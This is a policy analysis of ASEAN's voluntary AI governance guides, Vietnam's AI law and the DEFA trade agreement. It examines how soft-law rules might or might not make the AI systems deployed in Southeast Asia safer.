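# ASEAN's voluntary approach to AI governance and its effect on the safety of deployed models

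## ASEAN, non-binding rules and what counts as safety in a deployed model

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is an intergovernmental organisation of eleven states with roughly 700 million inhabitants. Since February 2024 it has published non-binding guidance on how companies and governments should handle artificial intelligence (AI). Among its members, Singapore relies mostly on voluntary frameworks, while Vietnam has had an AI statute in force since March 2026. Judging whether ASEAN's voluntary approach has made the AI systems in use across the region safer requires understanding how ASEAN makes rules and what "safer" means for a system that people already use.

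### How ASEAN decides

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN in Bangkok in 1967. Brunei joined in 1984, Vietnam in 1995, Laos and Myanmar in 1997 and Cambodia in 1999. The group then did not grow for a quarter of a century, according to News On AIR's *Timor-Leste Joins ASEAN as 11th Member* (2025). Timor-Leste applied in 2011. It became the eleventh member on 26 October 2025, according to ASEAN's *Forging a New Era* (2025). Older documents, including ASEAN's own AI guide, give the number as ten.

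The *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* is ASEAN's basic treaty. It makes the Summit, a twice-yearly meeting of heads of state or government, the supreme policy-making body, and it bases decisions on "consultation and consensus". In practice, governments negotiate until none of them objects, so each member holds something close to a veto. If consensus fails, the Summit may choose another way of deciding, but it consists of the same governments. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit. For economic commitments, the "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets some states go ahead and others join later, but all members must first agree to use it.

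Besides consensus, ASEAN follows the principle of non-interference in members' internal affairs. Every government would have to agree before a regional inspectorate could examine a Vietnamese bank's credit-scoring software or order an Indonesian ministry to switch off a chatbot, and even then such powers would be hard to reconcile with the Charter.

None of this prevents ASEAN from making binding agreements. Its members sign treaties with one another, most recently the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in November 2026, and the ASEAN Charter obliges them to pass domestic laws where its provisions require it. Governments therefore chose voluntary guidance for AI when a binding agreement was at least legally possible.

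### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law means written rules or guidance that set expectations but carry no legal duty or penalty. A binding rule is one that a court or regulator can enforce. Many rules fall between these two definitions. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000), a paper on international agreements, classifies rules by their obligation, precision and delegation. Obligation is whether a rule legally binds the parties it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously it defines the conduct it requires or forbids. Delegation is whether the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply it.

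Each answer is a matter of degree, and the three can vary independently. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property ranks high on all of them. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties in precise terms but gives almost no authority to anyone else. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. A binding agreement can also start weak and be strengthened later. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer bound its parties, but its commitments were so general that they required little. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added detailed rules.

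By these tests, ASEAN's *Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* of February 2024 (the ASEAN Guide) is near the soft end. It describes adoption as voluntary and does not displace any existing or future national law. It is moderately precise, because it defines its terms and offers a risk assessment template but leaves each organisation to adapt the advice to its own case. It delegates almost no authority, as ASEAN bodies may review and update the text but nobody can hear a complaint under it. A national AI statute imposes a much higher level of obligation. However, its precision may still depend on decrees the government has yet to issue, and its delegation on a regulator having the staff to act, so in its first months or years it may differ less from guidance than its legal status implies.

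"Voluntary" describes only the rules written specifically for AI. Other existing laws, such as data protection and banking law, also apply to AI systems and are called adjacent law here. *AI rules in South-east Asia* (Feliren, 2026), a business guide to the region, lists data protection laws and industry-specific rules as mandatory, along with the new AI regulations. A bank in a country with no AI statute is still accountable to its banking supervisor when its software turns down a loan.

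Abbott and colleagues deliberately left effects out of their definition, because counting compliance as part of what makes a rule "hard" would have prevented them from asking whether hard rules produce more compliance. They also did not treat more legalization as better in itself, and observed that states often use intermediate forms when they contest the norms and guard their autonomy closely, which is a fair description of ASEAN on AI. The distinction between a rule's form and its effects also matters for safety. Vietnam's statute is no evidence that a chatbot in Hanoi behaves better than one in Manila, nor does the softness of the ASEAN Guide show that companies ignore it.

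### What safety means for a system in use

A deployed model is safe to the extent that it avoids harmful, false, discriminatory or insecure behaviour towards the people it affects. Many of those people never use the system themselves. A job applicant may not know that an algorithm sorted the applications, and a borrower may see only that the loan was refused. This definition excludes hazards from AI systems that do not exist yet. It also does not count laboratory scores as safety in themselves, because a model may do well in an English-language test and still serve a Khmer-speaking customer badly.

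Three kinds of organisation have a hand in the result:

- The **developer** builds a model or AI system.
- The **provider** puts an AI system on the market under its own name. AI statutes use this word; the ASEAN Guide defines only developers and deployers.
- The **deployer**, such as a bank or hospital, uses an AI system in its work.

Suppose a Malaysian bank buys a customer-service chatbot from a software firm in Kuala Lumpur, which built it on a Californian company's large language model. The Californian company is the model's developer, the software firm is the chatbot's provider, and the bank is its deployer. One organisation can hold all these roles, as when a hospital writes its own diagnostic software and uses it on its wards.

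The example also shows why the safety of the model is separate from the safety of the finished system. The model's developer chooses the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests and decides how much to test it in each language. The developers of the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots are usually based in the United States or China. The local firms decide nearly everything else, including the chatbot's standing instructions, the documents it draws on, whether it can access customers' accounts, which answers a human checks and what happens after a complaint. A bank can make an unsafe system out of a carefully trained model by connecting it to an outdated list of fees or letting it read other customers' records, while even a mediocre model may do little damage if a clerk reviews every answer before it goes out.

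Rules made in Southeast Asia therefore affect local deployers more than foreign developers. A national regulator can instruct a local bank, and a voluntary guide can advise it, but neither has much influence over how a foreign laboratory trains its next model unless the country sets training requirements for access to its market. The ASEAN Guide touches on this problem when it advises deployers who buy systems from developers to work with them on transparency, though a mid-sized hospital may not be able to obtain much information from a large foreign supplier.

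### How many people use AI in the region

The best comparable figures come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or other content, during the period. The estimate uses anonymised usage data from Microsoft's own products, adjusted for differences in devices, internet access and population.

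| Country | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vietnam | 21.2% | 26.5% |
| Malaysia | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| Philippines | 17.1% | 20.1% |
| Indonesia | 11.7% | 14.1% |
| Thailand | 9.1% | 12.4% |
| Myanmar | 8.4% | 10.0% |
| Laos | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| Cambodia | 4.6% | 5.7% |
| World | 15.1% | 17.8% |

Microsoft lists no figure for Brunei or Timor-Leste. The Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reported in September that Microsoft's next release gave second-quarter 2026 figures of 18.8% for the world, 64.3% for Singapore and 13.4% for Thailand.

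A second estimate is much higher. Google, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain count 243 million AI users in Southeast Asia in their annual report on the region's digital economy, as cited in Radar Digital's *Southeast Asia has 243 million AI users in 2026* (2026). Applying Microsoft's percentages to rough working-age populations gives only about 80 million. A few months of growth cannot explain the gap, so the two estimates evidently measure different things, and any claim about harm "per user" will depend heavily on which one is used. Both sources rank Singapore first in AI use. The Google, Temasek and Bain report finds that about seven in ten of Singapore's working population use AI, at nearly six times the region's average intensity, according to CNA's *Singapore leading Southeast Asia in AI use and adoption* (2026).

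Both counts also miss a large part of what deployed model safety covers, because they leave out people who don't use AI themselves but are affected when others use it on them. For example, a Cambodian farmer who has never opened a chatbot can still be denied a loan because of a scoring model.

### From rule to safety in four steps

For a rule to make anyone safer, four things have to happen in order:

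1. A government or regional body adopts the rule.
2. An organisation changes its practice because of it.
3. The AI system then behaves differently.
4. Fewer people come to harm.

For example, a central bank might ask lenders to test their credit-scoring software for bias. The first step is complete when the central bank publishes the request, and the second when a lender starts testing before each launch. In the third step, the lender corrects what it finds, and the software stops giving lower scores to women who repay as reliably as men. In the fourth, fewer of these women are refused loans. The process can fail at any step. A lender may write a policy but run no tests, file the test results without acting on them, or fix the software while its loan officers keep overruling it to the disadvantage of women.

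Each step also requires different evidence. Legal texts document the first step, and surveys or audits of companies document the second. The third requires tests of the systems themselves, and the fourth requires records of complaints, losses and injuries. Because good evidence for one step is only weak evidence for the next, a count of adopted frameworks does not measure safety, even though it is the easiest evidence to compile.

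The last two steps also make attribution difficult, because developers sell the same models in countries with and without AI laws. Xinhua's *Thailand launches state-backed AI access scheme after 1.3 mln sign-ups* (2026) describes a scheme, opened in August 2026, that aims to give up to five million citizens access to more than 30 commercial models from over 14 developers. Thailand has no general AI statute. Vietnam has one, and its users can buy many of the same kinds of product. If a chatbot gives fewer dangerous medical answers in Vietnamese at the end of 2026 than it did a year earlier, the law may be the reason, but a new version of the model is at least as likely, and that version would have reached Bangkok and Manila too. Developers also have commercial motives for such work. Microsoft attributes part of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better, which no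 ASEAN rule required.

Comparing countries only partly shows whether a law makes deployed models safer. If a model's answers improve equally in Vietnam, which has a statute, and in the Philippines, which does not, the statute is probably not the cause. However, a developer that changes its model to satisfy one large market may find it cheaper to ship the same version everywhere. In that case the law has worked, but the comparison can't detect its effect because countries without the law benefit too. Comparing deployers is more informative, because two banks can run the same model under different rules and an outsider can look at what each did with it.

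Counts of harm can mislead when the number of users is growing. The share of Vietnamese using generative AI rose by about a quarter between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026. If harm per user had fallen by a tenth over the same months, total harm would still have risen by about 12%, and a newspaper reader would reasonably have concluded that things were getting worse.

### Main instruments, 2019 to 2026

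- **January 2019:** Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework
- **January 2020:** Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework, second edition
- **May 2022:** Singapore, AI Verify
- **July 2022:** Thailand, national AI action plan for 2022–2027
- **December 2023:** Indonesia, ministerial circular on AI ethics
- **February 2024:** ASEAN, Guide on AI Governance and Ethics
- **May 2024:** Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI
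- **September 2024:** Malaysia, National Guidelines on AI Governance and Ethics
- **January 2025:** ASEAN, Expanded Guide on generative AI
- **October 2025:** ASEAN, declaration on the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI Safe)
- **December 2025:** Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence passed
- **January 2026:** Singapore, Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI
- **March 2026:** Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence in force
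- **November 2026:** ASEAN, DEFA signed

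## What the two ASEAN guides ask companies and governments to do

The ASEAN Guide of February 2024 is mainly for companies and covers traditional AI, meaning systems that classify, predict or recommend, such as software that scores loan applications or detects fraud. It includes a risk procedure and a form with 39 questions. The Expanded Guide of January 2025 covers generative AI and is for officials who make policy at the ASEAN level. It has no similar procedure or form because its recommendations concern what ASEAN itself might do next.

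### How governments drafted the ASEAN Guide

ASEAN's digital masterplan to 2025 had already proposed regional guidance on AI ethics. Ministers agreed in February 2023 to write it, and Singapore led the talks, according to three sources in Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023). Singapore was also due to chair the digital ministers' meeting in early 2024, which endorsed the finished text.

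The Guide shows Singapore's influence. It cites the second edition of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, from January 2020, and the 39-question form is adapted from the framework's companion self-assessment guide. Three of the six organisations in the Guide's case studies are Singaporean: the health software firm UCARE.AI, the government's Smart Nation Group and the Ministry of Education. The drafters also used UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and the European Union's voluntary 2019 ethics guidelines.

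By 2023 the EU had moved on to a binding law, the AI Act, and wanted it to become a global benchmark. The EU and its member states sent officials to at least ten Asian countries to argue for strict rules, including a duty to disclose AI-generated content, according to Reuters' *EU wants AI Act to be global benchmark*. The response was lukewarm, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might stifle innovation.

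By October 2023, Meta, IBM, Google and other companies had received a confidential draft of the ASEAN Guide for comment, according to Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Unlike the EU's AI Act, the draft did not list any uses of AI as unacceptably risky. An IBM executive welcomed its closeness to the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Senior officials in three ASEAN countries thought the EU was regulating before anyone understood the technology's harms and benefits. The reporting does not establish that the companies changed the draft, although the result evidently suited a commercial audience, since ASEAN (2024) itself described the Guide as "business-friendly" in a bulletin for companies.

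### Principles, components and advice to governments

The Guide covers commercial, non-military uses of AI and starts from seven principles. Each comes with practical advice, mostly for deployers:

- Transparency and explainability: tell people that an AI system is in use and what part it plays in a decision, and be able to explain the result.
- Fairness and equity: test regularly for bias and correct it.
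- Security and safety: assess risks before launch, protect the system against attacks, and make sure a human can step in or the system can shut down safely.
- Human-centricity: design for people's benefit and avoid "dark patterns", which are design tricks that steer users into choices against their own interests.
- Privacy and data governance: follow data protection law and collect no unnecessary data.
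- Accountability and integrity: make particular people responsible for the system, and document and correct its errors.
- Robustness and reliability: test rigorously before launch, including with unexpected inputs.

The Guide divides the work of applying these principles inside a company into four components. The first is internal governance, for which the Guide suggests setting up an ethics board or using an existing risk committee. It says a dedicated board may be too onerous for a small company. The second is deciding how much a human should be involved in the system's decisions. The third is operations management, which covers the system from data collection through training and testing to monitoring after launch. The fourth is communication with customers, employees and others whom the system affects, including ways for them to complain.

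The advice to national governments focuses much more on promoting AI than on controlling it. Its five headings are training workers, supporting start-ups, funding research, encouraging companies to use governance tools, and educating the public. None of them includes passing an AI law, appointing a regulator or inspecting companies. At the regional level, the Guide proposes a working group on AI governance, a collection of case studies and an adaptation of the Guide for generative AI, which became the Expanded Guide. The working group would answer to ASEAN's senior digital officials and consult industry, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*.

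### From a risk rating to a human role

The procedure for deciding on human involvement is the most concrete part of the Guide. In outline, it works as follows:

1. **State the purpose.** The deployer writes down what the system is for, such as faster or more consistent decisions, and checks this purpose against the seven principles and the company's own values.
2. **Rate the harm.** It estimates how severe the harm could be and how probable it is. Relevant factors include effects on lives and livelihoods, the number of people affected, privacy, and whether the harm is lasting or reversible.
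3. **Assign a risk level.** Systems with low severity and low probability are minimal risk and may run with little human involvement. Medium-risk systems need an "appropriate" level of human control. High-risk systems need careful evaluation and tight human control.
4. **Choose the human role.** With a human in the loop, the system only recommends and a person decides. With a human over the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system decides alone and nobody can override it.
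5. **Complete Annex A.** This is the form with 39 questions, some open-ended and some yes-or-no, about objectives, governance, human involvement, operations and communication.
6. **Keep records and repeat.** The deployer documents its assessment for audits and possible challenges, and reviews it as the system or its risks change.

The third step has a logical gap because it leaves no category for medium risk. The Guide's chart sorts systems into four boxes by whether severity and probability are each high or low. Risk is minimal if both are low. High risk means high severity "and/or" high probability, which covers the other three boxes. An assessor can rate a system as medium risk only by adding a middle rating that the chart lacks.

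The wording also shifts between the third and fourth steps. A few lines after the "and/or" definition, the Guide generally recommends a human in the loop for systems with both high severity and high probability. A diagnostic program that very rarely makes a fatal mistake is therefore high-risk under the definition but falls outside the general recommendation. A hospital could cite the Guide to support either having a doctor decide every case or supervising the program more loosely.

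Human review does not guarantee safety either. The Guide warns of "automation bias", in which reviewers become so used to approving accurate outputs that they also approve the occasional wrong one. It advises reviewers to take the time to assess each recommendation but does not limit how many one person should handle in a day.

### A worked example: loan scoring in Indonesia

Suppose an Indonesian bank uses software to score 200,000 small-loan applications a year from market traders, and the software wrongly refuses 6,000 of them (3%). Two employees assess the system independently, and both follow the Guide in good faith.

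The first considers a single application. The sum is small, a refused trader can apply again or try another lender, and the chance of a wrongful refusal is 3%. She rates the severity and probability of harm as low, which makes the system minimal risk, and lets it decide alone.

Her colleague thinks about the traders as a group. Some who can't buy stock before a holiday will lose a large part of the year's income, and others will turn to more expensive lenders. With thousands of wrongful refusals a year, harm is practically certain. He rates both the severity and the probability of harm as high and wants a loan officer to make every decision.

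Both readings are consistent with the Guide. It lists livelihoods, reversibility and the number of people affected as relevant factors but does not weight them. It also does not specify whether probability means the risk to one applicant or the risk that somebody is harmed, or where "low" ends and "high" begins. It leaves the definition of harm and the calculation of both ratings to the context.

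The bank has a reason to prefer the first assessment. If each application took a loan officer ten minutes, reviewing them all would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of nearly twenty full-time employees. The Guide also allows deployers to consider whether human involvement is operationally feasible. This provision is meant for cases like high-speed trading, but a bank with a long queue of applicants could make a similar argument.

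Testing for bias raises the same difficulty. The Guide mentions credit scoring as a use that can perpetuate discrimination. It advises companies against letting characteristics such as gender or ethnicity drive decisions, but encourages them to use those characteristics to check the results. If credit-scoring software approved 75% of men and 70% of women, one assessor might call the gap discrimination and another might attribute it to differences in income. The Guide does not set an acceptable gap or choose between competing measures of fairness.

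The Guide is more helpful on what to tell a refused trader. One of its sample explanations tells applicants that they would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower, which gives them something to act on or dispute. The Guide also describes it as reasonable to offer human review of a fully automated decision that may have a significant impact. But the first assessor rated the impact as low, so she could decide that no review is necessary, and the traders would then lose the appeal as well as the loan officer.

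Annex A would not settle the disagreement. Each assessor would give a different answer to Question 3.1, which covers the probability and severity of harm. The form has no score or pass mark, and nobody outside the company receives it. Many of its suggestions begin with "consider". The column of suggested practices contains only "N.A." for the questions about whether the data are relevant and up to date, both of which are important in lending.

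The procedure is still useful because a bank that had never considered wrongful refusals would have to do so, and its written answers would give a later investigator a starting point. But two banks could complete the same form for the same software and give their customers very different protection.

### The Expanded Guide on generative AI

The mistakes of generative AI are harder to count than those of loan-scoring software. The Expanded Guide addresses six risks, which ASEAN carried over from the 2024 Guide:

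- Convincing mistakes, often called hallucinations, and the human-like manner in which systems present them
- Factually inaccurate answers and disinformation
- Deepfakes, impersonation and fraud
- Infringement of intellectual property
- Leaks of private or confidential information
- Bias inherited from training data

It then makes recommendations in nine policy areas:

| Policy area | What ASEAN might do |
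|---|---|
| Accountability | Develop a common view of how developers, cloud companies, deployers and users share responsibility |
| Data | Share datasets in regional languages and coordinate on personal data |
| Trusted development and deployment | Write guidelines on safety practices and agree on common elements of disclosure |
| Incident reporting | Agree on what counts as an incident and how to track and report one |
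| Testing and assurance | Develop regional benchmarks and a list of preferred testing tools |
| Security | Support the search for vulnerabilities, share knowledge and write guidelines on secure design |
| Content provenance | Share methods of identifying AI-generated content, such as digital watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Bring researchers and national safety institutes together |
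| AI for public good | Collect examples of responsible use and educate the public |

The table condenses fourteen recommendations, all under the heading "Areas for ASEAN to explore". The Expanded Guide makes no separate recommendations to national policymakers, although it invites member states to apply its contents voluntarily. As background to its recommendations for ASEAN, it describes good practice for companies, including red teaming (testing a system by deliberately trying to make it misbehave) and filtering a chatbot's inputs and outputs.

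**Incident reporting.** The Expanded Guide does not specify who should report AI incidents, to whom, how quickly or about what, all of which a working reporting system needs. It suggests that ASEAN develop a common understanding of how to define, track, document and report incidents, drawing on definitions from the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It favours adjusting any reporting to the severity of the incident, and notes that existing rules on data breaches and cybersecurity may already apply. A hospital might therefore have to notify an authority under those rules if its chatbot leaked a patient's records, but the Expanded Guide names no authority for it to notify if the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose.

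**Third-party testing.** The argument for outside testers is that they are impartial, and the Expanded Guide compares them with the external auditors used in finance and healthcare. It acknowledges that nobody has yet settled on a reliable testing method and that the region needs enough independent organisations to do the work. It therefore proposes preparing for such testing with an agreed list of tools and benchmarks that reflect the region's languages and cultures, and gives Singapore's testing toolkit, Project Moonshot, as an example. Such benchmarks could catch failures that English-language tests miss. The Expanded Guide does not identify any kind of system that should have an outside test before launch.

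**Disclosure.** The Expanded Guide compares good disclosure to the ingredient label on food: a developer would tell deployers and users enough about a model for them to decide whether and how to use it. But it doesn't specify what developers should disclose. It suggests that ASEAN look at guidelines on common elements, and it repeatedly stresses the need to protect trade secrets. The 2024 Guide is more practical, because it advises deployers to include a duty to provide information in their contracts with developers. This may work for a bank that commissions software from a local firm, but not for a small business that accepts a foreign developer's standard terms online.

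A separate short chapter covers "frontier" risks, those of the most advanced models, and leaves them "for future consideration". These risks include help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, and systems that escape human control or pursue goals harmful to people. In January 2025, ASEAN said the most capable models were not yet widespread in the region and reported a broad consensus that existing technology could not escape human control. The chapter also includes risks that already existed, such as more sophisticated scams and non-consensual deepfake pornography, although deepfakes are also among the six present risks.

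The Expanded Guide relied more visibly on one company than the first guide did. Its drafters consulted experts from the consultancy Accenture and presented the company's internal AI programme as one of four model cases. They also took their estimate of generative AI's economic value, nearly S$6 trillion for the wider Asia-Pacific region through 2038, from an Accenture report. The guide's partial list of works consulted includes papers by Google, Meta and Microsoft but none by a consumer or digital-rights group. People who might have pressed for a right to complain or a duty to report therefore had a less visible part in the drafting than a company that sells AI services. That doesn't make the advice wrong, and consultancies know how companies deploy these systems.

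### Which recommendations an outsider could check

A voluntary rule can still influence a company if customers, journalists or researchers can find out whether the company complies. The recommendations in the two guides differ greatly in how easily outsiders can check compliance.

| Recommendation | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Tell users that a chatbot is an AI system | Yes, by using the chatbot |
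| Provide a contact for questions and complaints | Yes, by looking for it and writing to it |
| Explain a decision to the person it affects | Yes, by asking refused applicants |
| Set up the regional working group and publish benchmarks | Yes, from ASEAN's publications |
| Complete Annex A | Only with access to the company's files |
| Record where training data came from | Only with access to the company's files |
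| Test for bias before launch | Only with access to the company's files |
| Use "sufficiently representative" data | No, because the Guide does not define "sufficiently" |
| Apply an "appropriate" level of human control | No, because any level could qualify |
| Respect human-centred values | No, because the Guide provides no test |

The recommendations in the first four rows mostly concern what a company tells people. Those in the middle rows deal more directly with how a system behaves, but neither guide gives anyone a right to see the files. An outsider could partly make up for this by submitting pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. But if the approval rates differed, the bank could reply that the Guide sets no limit on the difference.

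Even with full access, two inspectors could look at the same evidence and disagree about whether a company had complied with the last three rows. Most of the Expanded Guide's recommendations are similarly hard to assess. Anyone can see whether ASEAN has published a list of testing tools, but it is hard to tell when eleven governments have reached a "common understanding" of an incident. The Expanded Guide also sets no deadlines, so an item that ASEAN never takes up would not count as a failure.

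### Criticism and the case for flexibility

The most detailed critique of the ASEAN Guide is *From Paper to Practice* (Fong, 2024), by an economist at the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore. Fong warns that the flexibility of a voluntary approach could make the Guide ineffective. Her more specific objections concern companies' ability to follow it and the position of people AI has already harmed.

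Following the Guide costs money, since a company may need technical, risk and compliance staff. Large firms pay more in total but less per employee, so the Guide could widen the gap between them and small firms. Qualified staff are also scarce. Fong cites an industry estimate that the world was short of four million cybersecurity professionals in 2023, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific. These figures are only indirect evidence, because they concern data protection and cybersecurity in general, and nobody had yet measured the cost of following the Guide. The Guide partly addresses this problem by letting small companies concentrate on their main risks. Fong also suggests phasing in safeguards, starting where AI can do the most harm, and offering small firms tax breaks or matching grants for training.

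She also finds that governments and companies are not equally prepared for AI. Singapore's government leads the region in a readiness index by the consultancy Oxford Insights. Yet in a survey by the technology company Cisco, 71% of organisations in Indonesia were rated fully or moderately prepared, against 48% in Singapore. Cisco asked business leaders to judge their own organisations, so the difference may partly reflect Indonesian optimism or Singaporean caution. The survey covered only organisations with at least 500 employees, which excludes the small firms that concern Fong most.

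Fong's strongest objection is that the Guide advises companies on how to avoid harm but offers victims little once harm has happened. She recommends adding AI to existing laws, such as those on copyright and electronic commerce, because this is quicker than drafting new ones. She also recommends strengthening the institutions that enforce these laws. In the loan example, a trader could ask the bank for a review, but the Guide offers him no further recourse if the bank refuses. Fong acknowledges that some ASEAN members lack the basic laws such remedies would depend on. In the World Bank's 2021 ranking for the rule of law, ASEAN's high-income members averaged the 89th percentile, while Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam were all below the 50th.

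Organisations concerned with human rights have objected to how ASEAN drafts such documents. In *GNI Recommendations for the Proposed ASEAN Guidelines*, the Global Network Initiative, an alliance of technology companies, rights groups, academics and investors, urged ASEAN to publish a draft of its separate, proposed guidelines on digital platforms, extend the consultation and let more groups take part. The complaint also applies to the ASEAN Guide, whose 2023 draft was confidential, though companies were among those who received it.

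Fong nevertheless defends keeping the Guide voluntary. ASEAN has no central legislature, and its members differ so much in digital skills and regulatory capacity that she thinks a more ambitious scheme would not have worked. When she wrote, Brunei and Laos had no AI governance policy, while Singapore had been revising its framework for years. A common guide gave Brunei and Laos a starting point. Detailed top-down rules might also have required safeguards that did not suit the firms applying them. An article in LawTech.Asia, a publication on law and technology, argues that Southeast Asian governments should not copy the EU, China or the United States, and that the two ASEAN guides already give them a basis for domestic frameworks adapted to the region.

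This defence explains why the guides are not binding much better than it explains why they are so vague. Guidance can be precise without being binding. ASEAN could have published a worked example for credit scoring that suggested an error rate above which a loan officer should review refusals, and left every bank free to ignore it. A regulator with few staff might find such an example more useful than a general principle, because it would have less to work out. The likely objection is that one threshold would not suit every country and industry, and the Guide does observe that medicine requires more caution than online shopping. Separate examples for a few industries would answer much of that objection, though ten governments would have had to agree on the numbers.

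### What the case studies can prove

A guide's text documents only the first of the four steps from rule to safety. The case studies describe what organisations do in practice, so they might seem to document the second as well. The Indonesian company Gojek, which runs a ride-hailing and payments app, tests its models against fixed benchmarks before launch. At the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, a management committee vets AI projects. Singapore's government requires its product teams to get approval before testing a chatbot on outside users and again before releasing it.

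However, the Guide cannot have caused the practices these accounts describe, because they were already in place when ASEAN published it with the accounts inside. UCARE.AI credits Singapore's framework. The cases are also favourable by design, since the Guide presents such collections as a way for organisations to promote themselves as responsible users of AI. Only the UCARE.AI case includes a figure for how well a system works, reporting that the company's software predicts hospital bills with 82% accuracy. It doesn't explain how the company measured accuracy, how good the hospitals' earlier estimates were, or how far off the remaining 18% of predictions were.

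The Expanded Guide asserts that industry and society are already dealing effectively with many of the risks of generative AI, but it cites no test or survey to support this.

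## What ASEAN as an organisation can enforce

ASEAN cannot enforce an AI rule against a company. Its treaties bind member governments, and a bank in Jakarta has to follow a rule only if Indonesia writes it into national law. Among ASEAN's main instruments on AI, only DEFA is legally binding, and its AI provisions probably commit governments to little more than cooperation. Regional texts can therefore affect deployed models mainly by shaping national law. Two older ASEAN cases, on data protection and smoke from forest fires, give some idea of how often that happens.

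### Four regional instruments

Abbott and colleagues' classification (obligation, precision and delegation) applies to committees and plans as well as to the two guides. The Working Group on AI Governance, which the ASEAN Guide proposed, brings together officials from the member governments. The Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030 advises those governments on preparing for AI. ASEAN AI Safe is a network for cooperation on AI safety, and DEFA is a trade agreement for the digital economy.

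| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group on AI Governance | None | Low: it drafts and coordinates | None: ministers decide |
| Responsible AI Roadmap | None | Moderate at most: suggested steps | None |
| ASEAN AI Safe | Political commitment only | Low: broad areas of cooperation | None: a secretariat can organise work but not inspect anyone |
| DEFA | Binding on governments | Varies by subject, probably low on AI | Uncertain for AI |

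A body with a low score can still be useful. Officials in the Working Group prepare texts that ministers later endorse, and a government that writes the first draft can have a great deal of influence, as Singapore did with the ASEAN Guide. But the group cannot make a member act on a text, and companies do not have to answer its letters.

### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders announced the network in a declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. The declaration opens by reaffirming a shared interest in unlocking AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025). Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year, offered to host the secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. The network is meant to connect researchers and officials, spread good practice and train people in countries with little expertise.

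A leaders' declaration is a political promise. It does not oblige a member to join a joint test, hand over an incident report or pay a contribution, and it gives the secretariat no right to demand a model from a developer.

A safety body can do useful work without such powers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the companies that build them, which it can do because it has its own engineers and a government budget. ASEAN AI Safe could do something similar on a smaller scale, for example by testing the same medical questions in Khmer, Lao and Burmese on the chatbots people in those countries use. Publishing the results might embarrass a developer into fixing a fault. The network would need staff, computing power and money for this, which a declaration does not provide. Showing that the network had made anyone safer would require tracing a change in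 a product back to published tests or shared incident reports.

### What DEFA requires on AI

Trade ministers from all eleven members signed DEFA in Metro Manila on 14 November 2026, after negotiations that ran from September 2023 to May 2026. Singapore's trade ministry had expected to release the text at signing, but it was not published then. *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (蕃新聞, 2026) checked two state news agencies and the ministry on 15 November and found neither the agreement's articles nor the ratification procedure. The evidence on the AI provisions therefore comes from officials, reporters and analysts, whose descriptions differ.

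Cepeda (2026), reporting for Singapore's Straits Times in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, gives the strongest description of the agreement (DEFA). She calls it the group's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy and includes AI among the subjects of its "common rules". ASEAN's (2026) statement on the end of the negotiations mentions AI only as an example of the emerging technologies that DEFA covers, which it lists between competition policy and the mobility of digital workers. Nuval (2026), in *Newly inked ASEAN agreement promises 'more seamless, secure, interconnected' digital market*, presents AI as a technology that members plan to use for innovation, which is closer to promoting AI than to controlling it.

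Only one of these accounts directly addresses the legal force of the AI provisions. *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, expected them to set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice, without binding obligations, because most members had no domestic AI regulation and so there was no common standard to enforce. The analysis dates from November 2025, half a year before negotiators settled the last issues, and they may have strengthened the wording since. The reasoning still holds because most members still have no AI statute, although Vietnam passed one in December 2025.

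A binding treaty with a soft AI clause would also be normal. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, signed in 2020, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand agreed that they "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. The treaty is binding, but a government that makes a modest effort and achieves nothing has arguably complied. If DEFA uses similar language, it will give an Indonesian borrower no new protection.

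#### Could anyone bring a case?

Under a 2004 ASEAN protocol on economic disputes, which members revised in 2019, a government can ask a panel to rule on whether another member has broken an economic agreement. DEFA's text will specify whether this procedure applies to the AI article. Some trade agreements exempt digital matters. For example, the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), which joins ASEAN with five other Asia-Pacific economies, excludes its electronic commerce chapter from its dispute procedure.

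Even if the AI article is subject to dispute settlement, a case is unlikely. Member governments have avoided ASEAN's own dispute panels. When the Philippines objected to Thailand's treatment of imported cigarettes, it took the complaint to the World Trade Organization in 2008. A panel would also have little to decide if members had promised only to cooperate. Only governments can bring cases, so a patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could not use the procedure.

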